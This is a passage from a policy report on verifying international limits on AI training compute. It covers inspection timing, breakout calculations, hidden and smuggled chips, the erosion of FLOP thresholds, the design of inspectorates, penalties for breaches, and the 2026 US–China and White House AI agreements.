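Removing the chips from a data center also makes a violation easier to recognise and interrupt, because other governments could demand that the trucks bringing them back turn around before any chip is used. If the chips stay in place behind a locked breaker, the first sign may be a single broken seal or a meter that no longer reads zero.

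### How often to check each kind of site

Suppose a verifier needs three days to interpret an alarm and governments need two weeks to respond, though the New Jersey case suggests that governments would need longer. These steps would use up 17 days of warning, which the next table subtracts from the time the operator would need.

| Site | Longest gap if the aim is to stop 10²⁴ FLOP | Longest gap if the aim is to stop 10²⁶ FLOP |
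|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100-equivalents, running or behind locked breakers | No gap is short enough | 12 days |
| 100,000 in a sealed store | No gap is short enough | 3 weeks |
| Building that never received chips | 4 months | 5 months |
| 1,000 behind locked breakers | 12 days | Nearly 8 years |
| 16 anywhere | Nearly 5 years | Centuries |

These are upper limits, and a sensible verifier would check more often. Monthly visits to an empty building would leave a comfortable margin as long as the owner has no chips hidden nearby. If the owner does, the building is no safer than one with a sealed store of chips.

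A violation goes undetected until evidence of it reaches the verifier. A meter may take a reading every second, but if inspectors collect the readings once a month, they could learn of a violation a month late. Seals preserve evidence that somebody opened them, but inspectors still have to check them to find out. At a site that is already running, switching to training may leave no physical trace, so instruments have to record continuously and somebody has to check the records quickly.

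If responding to an alarm took 17 days, a large site with its chips installed could finish a 10²⁴ FLOP run before anyone stopped it, even if the alarm were instant. A verifier could ask for automatic shutdown or reduce the number of chips on site. By the same formula, about 1,700 H100-equivalents could stay installed behind locked breakers, because they would take 17 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The rest would have to be moved far enough away that bringing them back would take more than two weeks.

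A government that cares only about runs of 10²⁶ FLOP has a much easier task, because weekly checks of a locked site would be enough. The choice of compute limit therefore affects the cost of inspection more than any improvement in seals or meters would.

Sites that are allowed to run existing models are harder to verify, because they could start unapproved work without being switched back on. David (in Somerville) (2026) judges in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that the tools for checking what chips compute aren't ready to deploy. If governments agreed to pause training now, they would probably have to close data centers and use inspectors and satellites to check that the sites stayed closed, until better tools allowed them to reopen.

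### Computing outside the declared sites

These intervals apply only to sites that the verifier knows about. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that about 99 percent of the computing that matters for AI is in large data centers that countries could declare. The other 1 percent or so is elsewhere, and an owner might also hide a large data center instead of declaring it. The AI Futures Project thinks an agreement might keep the unmonitored share as low as 0.1 percent, the optimistic end of its 80 percent confidence range. The analysis of inference-only sites in the previous section assumed that a cheating government would hide about 5 percent of its computing.

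Even a small hidden share would be a large number of chips. If the world has about 20 million H100-equivalents, as figures from Epoch AI imply, the hidden 0.1 percent would be 20,000, enough to reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a day and a half and 10²⁶ in about five months. One percent would be 200,000, which could reach 10²⁶ in two weeks. These times assume that one government controls all the hidden chips and can use them together, but many would belong to small, unconnected owners.

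Smuggling shows that large numbers of chips can move outside official channels. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total computing power. The Chinese government may know about these chips and might declare them under a treaty. But if it left 5 percent of China's roughly 2 million H100-equivalents undeclared, that would be 100,000, as many as the site in the timeline has.

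The hidden stock of chips may also grow. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites an Epoch AI forecast that the number of AI chips will double roughly every nine months and reach about 200 million by the end of 2028. A hidden share of 0.1 percent would then be about 200,000 chips. Tracking new chips from the factory could prevent this growth, but it wouldn't find chips that are already missing.

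Undeclared computing limits how much a verifier gains from stricter checks at declared sites. Suppose those checks make forbidden training 100 times slower at declared sites but don't slow it at undeclared ones. The table shows how much of the world's training capacity would remain available to cheaters.

| Slowdown at declared sites | 0.1% undeclared | 1% undeclared | 5% undeclared |
|---|---|---|---|
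| 10 times | 10.1% | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| 100 times | 1.1% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| 1,000 times | 0.2% | 1.1% | 5.1% |
| Complete stop | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If 1 percent of chips are undeclared, slowing the declared chips by a factor of 100 instead of 10 removes most of the remaining capacity. Going from a factor of 1,000 to a complete stop removes almost nothing, and governments would do more good by spending the money on finding hidden chips. If 5 percent are undeclared, the same is already true of going beyond a factor of 100.

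Current methods haven't reached that point. Dean and Larsen hope to reach a 6 percent error with robust auditing. An error of that size could hide more computing at declared sites than the 1 percent outside them, so better accounting would still help.

Finding hidden sites requires different methods from checking known data centers. Baker and colleagues suggest whistleblower programs, staff interviews and national intelligence work. They define large-scale use as thousands of chips running for several months. A project with 1,000 H100-equivalents could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a month, so enforcing a strict treaty would require finding much smaller projects than their methods are meant to catch.

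How much a hidden site matters also depends on what everyone else is allowed to do. Kokotajlo argues that a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up with the open projects that Plan A allows. Under a long halt like the one MIRI proposes, no open projects would be advancing, so a few months' warning could matter much more.

### Why a fixed limit weakens

All these calculations hold the amount of computation fixed, but the computation a cheater needs to train a capable model keeps falling. If it falls to a third each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, the chip cluster that inspectors need to watch shrinks just as fast. After about two and a half years, a single H100 could do what 16 could do when the treaty began.

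The next table shows the effect on a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents that wants to match a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP today.

| Years from now | FLOP needed | Breakout time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 26 hours |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 9 hours |

Soon after the fourth year, the operator could train that model without exceeding the 10²⁴ limit. Progress can also come in jumps. The draft cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed about sevenfold on its own. MIRI would restrict research on new algorithms because a jump could shorten everyone's breakout time with little warning.

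A low limit on training compute may weaken more slowly than the average rate of algorithmic progress suggests. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many new algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. He gives the hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If many improvements follow this pattern, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would stay effective longer than one of 10²⁶.

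The higher limit is already out of date for some purposes. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, and many took far less. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, disclosed this on 4 December, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. A treaty that banned only training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP would therefore have allowed most of the year's Claude models, even with perfect enforcement.

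Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms, and that progress could speed up as AI does more of the research. When Anthropic supported SB 53, a California AI law, it called 10²⁶ FLOP a starting point. Since June it has recommended 10²⁵, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*.

Regulators could try to limit something closer to capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after its first stage of training (lower is better). Kaplan (2026) replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure misses the later stage of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss, about 0.90, yet scored 127 and 149 on an index that combines many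 tests. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

Kaplan would add tests of finished models, outside auditors inside the companies and a delay before a company uses a new model to develop the next one. The tests would measure danger more directly than a FLOP count does. But they can't stop a secret training run, because nobody can test a model until it exists. Inspectors at a data center would still need a limit they can check from the number of chips and how long the chips run.

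Governments could lower the compute limit as algorithms improve, but this would give them less warning. If a government cut its limit from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ FLOP, the breakout time at a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would fall from 29 days to three. Locked breakers and a 17-day response would no longer be enough at that site, so the operator would have to move most of the chips out.

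## Who would inspect, and would governments and companies accept it?

Closing a data hall or removing its chips requires an order from someone with legal power over the site and a check by someone outsiders trust. One organization may not be able to do both. A government can send police to a data center in its own country, but a rival government may not trust its report. Foreign inspectors would convince the rival more easily but couldn't force the operator to do anything.

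### Three kinds of inspector

The verifier could be a national regulator, a rival state that accepts inspections in return, or an international body with many members. The table shows how approval to switch on a data center might work under each.

| | National regulator | Two rival states | International body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Any site, meter or record that national law covers | Only what both governments agree to show | What the treaty allows, under the same rules for every member |
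| Independence | Answers to the site's own government | Independent of the operator, but has its own reasons to spy | Staff from many countries, though powerful members may control it |
| Legal force over companies | Fines, closure orders and prosecution | None, unless national law adds it | None, unless national law adds it |
| Who grants approval | The regulator | The host government, once the rival agrees | The host government, once the body certifies the site |
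| Who can withdraw it | The regulator or a court | The host government, or the rival by ending its consent | The host government, or the body by ending its certificate |
| What follows a breach | The regulator closes the site and can prosecute | The rival protests, imposes sanctions or stops complying itself | The body reports to its members, who decide what to do |

A national regulator could start soonest because it needs no treaty. Plan A would build on national regulation by requiring chip factories, their customers and data centers to register with their government and submit to inspections, according to Astral Codex Ten. But a regulator can be lax or confused, as Texas was during its pause on permits, and a foreign government might suspect that any leniency was deliberate.

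Rival states have inspected each other before. Under their missile treaties, the United States and the Soviet Union were each responsible for checking the other. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, borrows from this approach. American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve mid-sized training runs. Either country's inspectors could refuse a run or demand changes, but they couldn't remove storage devices.

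If activation approvals worked the same way, each country could keep the other's new data centers closed for reasons unrelated to AI safety. One protection would be automatic consent once a site passes a published list of checks, as under the NRC's combined licence for reactors.

No international inspectorate for AI computing exists yet, though the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) calls computing power one of the most promising places to check what AI developers do. The MIRI draft would create a technical body that could pause any monitored training run that showed worrying capabilities. The body wouldn't be very independent, because a council initially made up of the United States and China would appoint its head, set its budget and decide whether to approve "challenge" inspections of suspicious sites. Either country could veto the body's decisions.

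The council would also need consensus to act, which would seem to let each country block a challenge inspection on its own territory. Under the treaty that bans chemical weapons, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the treaty's council vote against it within 12 hours. This is a better rule for data centers, although no country has yet used it.

Another difficulty is that Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, can't join most international bodies. The MIRI draft points to a possible solution in the IAEA, which already inspects Taiwan's nuclear plants under an agreement that includes the United States.

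Both international arrangements would still need national laws to bind private companies. The US Congress passed such a law for the chemical weapons treaty in 1998, but it lets the president refuse any inspection that might threaten national security. China would presumably want the same right, and both countries might use it for military data centers. If such exemptions covered 5 percent of the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, about a million would go unchecked, enough to complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about three days if used together.

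War on the Rocks outlines a combination of national and joint oversight that may be easier to accept. National law would require companies to keep records that nobody can secretly alter. A jointly run office would receive a narrow set of reports, compare them with the chip register and ask for access if something looked wrong. If this arrangement were used for activation approvals, the national regulator would keep the power to open and close sites, and the joint office would tell the other country whether the regulator was doing its job.

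### What would follow a breach

A fine has to be large to deter cheating. Suppose the operator of the 100 MW site has approval for 20,000 H100-equivalents but runs all 88,000. The Carnegie study estimates the full site's sales at nearly $200 million a month, so the extra chips would bring in about $155 million of that. If the operator had a 50 percent chance of escaping detection, the fine for a one-month violation would have to exceed $310 million to make cheating unprofitable. DataOne's fine in New Jersey was about a third of a percent of that amount.

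Even a large fine might not deter a company that expected to gain a much better model. A regulator could suspend the approval and order the company to delete the model it had trained. The US Federal Trade Commission has ordered such deletions, for instance after the photo app Everalbum trained face recognition on users' pictures without proper consent. But a regulator can't easily confirm that every copy has been deleted.

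Under the MIRI draft, governments would first respond to a breach with diplomacy and economic sanctions. If those failed, they could take other steps to disrupt the offending project, though the draft sets up a process for resolving disputes before that happens. War on the Rocks recommends that governments agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the penalty would be, so they don't have to negotiate it while the chips are running.

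The agreed response should depend on how bad the violation is, since many will be mistakes. For the 100 MW site, it might look like this:

- **A wrong serial number or late report:** the operator has 24 days to correct it.
- **A broken seal or blocked meter:** the affected hall loses power within an hour, and inspectors enter the same day.
- **An unapproved training run:** the whole site closes, inspectors seal the storage devices, and both governments meet within two days.

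The second response has to work without a meeting, because a large site can pass 10²⁴ FLOP in hours.

### Why proof of compliance exposes secrets

The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman have an explanation for why arms control is so rare, which War on the Rocks applied to AI in August 2026. A government has to see enough to be confident that its rival is complying, but what it sees may also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. A deal is possible only if some level of access is enough for the inspecting side and tolerable for the other. Sometimes no such level exists, even when both sides would prefer to stop arming.

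The fear is reasonable. In the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications.

The problem is worst when satellites can't provide enough evidence and a single building houses both permitted and forbidden work. Vaynman and fellow political scientist Tristan Volpe compare missile silos with biotechnology. A silo is large, stays in one place and has one purpose. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may hold valuable secrets unrelated to weapons.

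War on the Rocks places AI data centers somewhere between silos and fermenters. Within a data center, a hall that must stay off is more like a silo, while one that may run only some programs is more like a fermenter.

| Evidence | What it confirms | What else a rival could learn |
|---|---|---|
| A zero reading from a disconnected hall | The chips are off | Almost nothing |
| The chip register | How much the site could run | How quickly the country could start a large project, and what equipment it lacks |
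| Power readings from a running hall | Roughly how much is running | When experiments start and how often equipment fails |
| Network traffic | Whether racks are working together | How the company organizes its training |
| Job logs, code and interviews | What the work is for | The research itself, and which sites do military work |

The last row matters to companies as much as to governments, because a rival company could benefit from the same information. An approval that only keeps halls switched off needs little more than what the first two rows list, so it should be much easier to negotiate than one that limits what running chips may do.

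### Evidence that reveals only compliance

Keeping the evidence inside the site and releasing only the conclusion could ease this conflict. Amodo, which builds equipment for this and so has an interest in the idea, says governments should agree on a short list of claims to check. Everything else, including model weights and customer data, would stay private. Harack and colleagues propose installing special-purpose verification hardware in each data center. They also propose building one data center that both sides have inspected, which could run the sensitive checks without revealing the data. The replay and zero-knowledge methods described earlier serve the same purpose.

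Analyzing measurements inside the site could greatly reduce the data that leaves it. A power meter that takes 20 readings a second produces about 630 million readings a year. If a device inside the site analyzed them and sent out one yes-or-no answer a day, the verifier would receive 365 answers a year.

According to War on the Rocks, the equipment would need "filterability", meaning that it could separate proof of compliance from everything else and that the inspected side could check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The publication says it is still conjecture whether anyone can do this when the opponent is a powerful government.

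It also argues, more unusually, that better analysis can make the problem worse. AI can help a verifier spot a forbidden training run, but it can also extract more from evidence that looks harmless. Regular reports of a site's total computing might show how often a company starts new experiments. A rival could combine them with satellite images, job advertisements and research papers to estimate when the next model will be ready. The rival could also store the reports and analyze them again in five years with better AI. A government therefore has to decide what to reveal without knowing what a rival will later be able to learn from it.

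Revealing less also leaves more doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents of the agreement can point to that doubt and demand more access, which the other side may refuse.

Careful design could reduce some of these leaks. A site could report only at fixed times, and only whether it is within the limit, so that its reports wouldn't show when work started. This is easy for a closed hall, where the correct report is always the same. The operator could also keep the detailed records on site and erase them after an agreed period. But inspectors would need those records to investigate an alarm, so erasing them too soon would also protect cheaters.

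An AI Frontiers article takes nearly the opposite view and proposes giving inspectors broad, read-only access now to a company's internal messages, code, work logs and computing records. It argues that this would reveal little that rivals can't already get, because employees change jobs and publish their work, and foreign governments can hack the companies or bribe insiders.

That argument is stronger for commercial research than for military work. Even for commercial research, an inspector with full access would get complete and current information, while a thief gets only fragments. Governments that tolerate some theft may still refuse to hand over the rest.

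### What the United States and China have agreed

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping met three times between May and November 2026. After their September summit in Washington, the White House released a fact sheet announcing a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. The countries also agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

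According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, Trump claimed that the United States led in AI by at least a year and said the agreement didn't mean it would slow down. He added, "I'm not looking to open it up."

On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, and he warned against illusions about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

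Presidents Xi and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination on AI risks and for AI to stay under human control. Three days earlier, the United States had issued new limits on remote access to advanced chips, which China opposed.

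Back in Washington the next day, Trump said he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". He gave no details of what they would be, when the countries would negotiate them or how they would apply (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

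None of these announcements limits computing or lets either country inspect a data center. The incident channel is the most useful for verification because it commits each side to share information with the other. The two governments could extend it to include notice before a large data center starts up. Each could then use satellites to look for large sites that had started without notice, and neither would have to admit inspectors. There is a precedent in the 1988 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches.

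Trump also said in November that he wouldn't allow American companies to build data centers abroad, which suggests he may not accept the more ambitious plans. Plan A, for example, would put American data centers in Mongolia, within China's reach. Trump and Xi are expected to meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

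### The White House accord

American companies have made promises too. On 29 September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control:

1. The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behavior, during training and afterwards.
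2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
3. An independent outside auditor checks it as well.
4. A committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that managers fix any problems.

The accord on AI standards between Trump and AI company leaders is voluntary. Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) reported in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies would police each other. He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026).

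Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* explains why the accord binds nobody. Its author worked for the committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. By law, that committee's agreements with companies must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the accord, by contrast, the signers say only that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers. The word "will" appears just once, where the companies promise to meet regularly. Nothing in the accord changes their commercial reasons to keep building more capable models.

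The third layer could still become useful if Congress made it compulsory, because outside auditors would then have legal access to the companies that use the largest data centers. But the accord doesn't say who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out. An auditor the company chooses and pays would not convince China, and perhaps not an American regulator either. The four layers also concern models and don't limit how much computing a company may run.

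In July 2026, over a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international work on tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, according to AI Frontiers. This support shows real interest in verification, but helping to develop tools is a much smaller commitment than letting foreign inspectors into a data center.

### Cheap equipment and difficult politics

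The cost of equipment probably won't be the main obstacle. Kokotajlo estimates that monitoring would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of a new data center, or $2.7 million to $27 million for the 100 MW site. By the Carnegie study's figures, the owner would lose as much if the opening were delayed by 2 to 18 days. Companies may therefore care more about how fast inspectors work than about the price of the meters. However, Kokotajlo supports the plan, and nobody has yet tested his estimate by equipping a full-size site.

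Finding enough inspectors could be harder. If all the world's AI chips were in sites like this one, there would be about 230 such sites. Ten resident inspectors at each would mean about 2,300 inspectors, whose salaries would total roughly $180 million to $300 million a year. Larger sites would need fewer inspectors per chip, but sites that run complicated work would need more specialists.

Estimates of when verification could be ready seem to conflict partly because they refer to different tasks. Scher and Thiergart say that physical inspections could begin immediately if inspectors had access to the sites. Harack and colleagues expect that the harder task of checking what chips compute would take a few years of serious effort. They assume that algorithms improve quickly, that companies can spread training over many small sites and that inspectors must check even secret military work. An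 agreement that didn't require checking secret military work could be ready sooner.

Friedman thinks such estimates don't address the main problem, which is that even perfect monitoring wouldn't give the two governments a reason to sign. He also notes that Plan A needs governments to account for about 99 percent of the world's AI computing in roughly three years. By the project's own assessment, important work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring hasn't started or is behind schedule.

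Friedman argues that the American and Chinese governments could both fear uncontrolled AI and still find no terms that both would accept, because of who would gain from a deal. Plan A would give Chinese companies access to American algorithms and time to catch up, which Washington is likely to reject. Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as an attempt to hold China back. Trump's remark about not opening up while the United States is ahead suggests that Friedman is right about the American side, at least for now.

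Friedman reports that the people who wrote the plan aren't very optimistic either, individually giving it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. Since they also see roughly even odds that the deal would later fail, their estimates imply a 2 to 8 percent chance that governments adopt the plan and keep it in good condition for a decade. A narrower agreement to keep certain halls switched off should be more likely, since each side would give up less.

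Friedman would start with notices, limited inspections of civilian sites and concessions that either side can reverse. IFP, an American think tank, recommends steps the United States could take alone, including building a fully verifiable data center and improving intelligence agencies' ability to monitor other countries' computing.

Judging by nuclear arms control, this technical work can help governments agree, though perhaps slowly. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed for years about how to verify it. In 1988 each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. They then agreed on detailed verification rules, and the treaty took effect in 1990. In a similar experiment for AI, American and Chinese engineers could each try to cheat the other side's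 monitoring equipment at a small data center that holds no real secrets.
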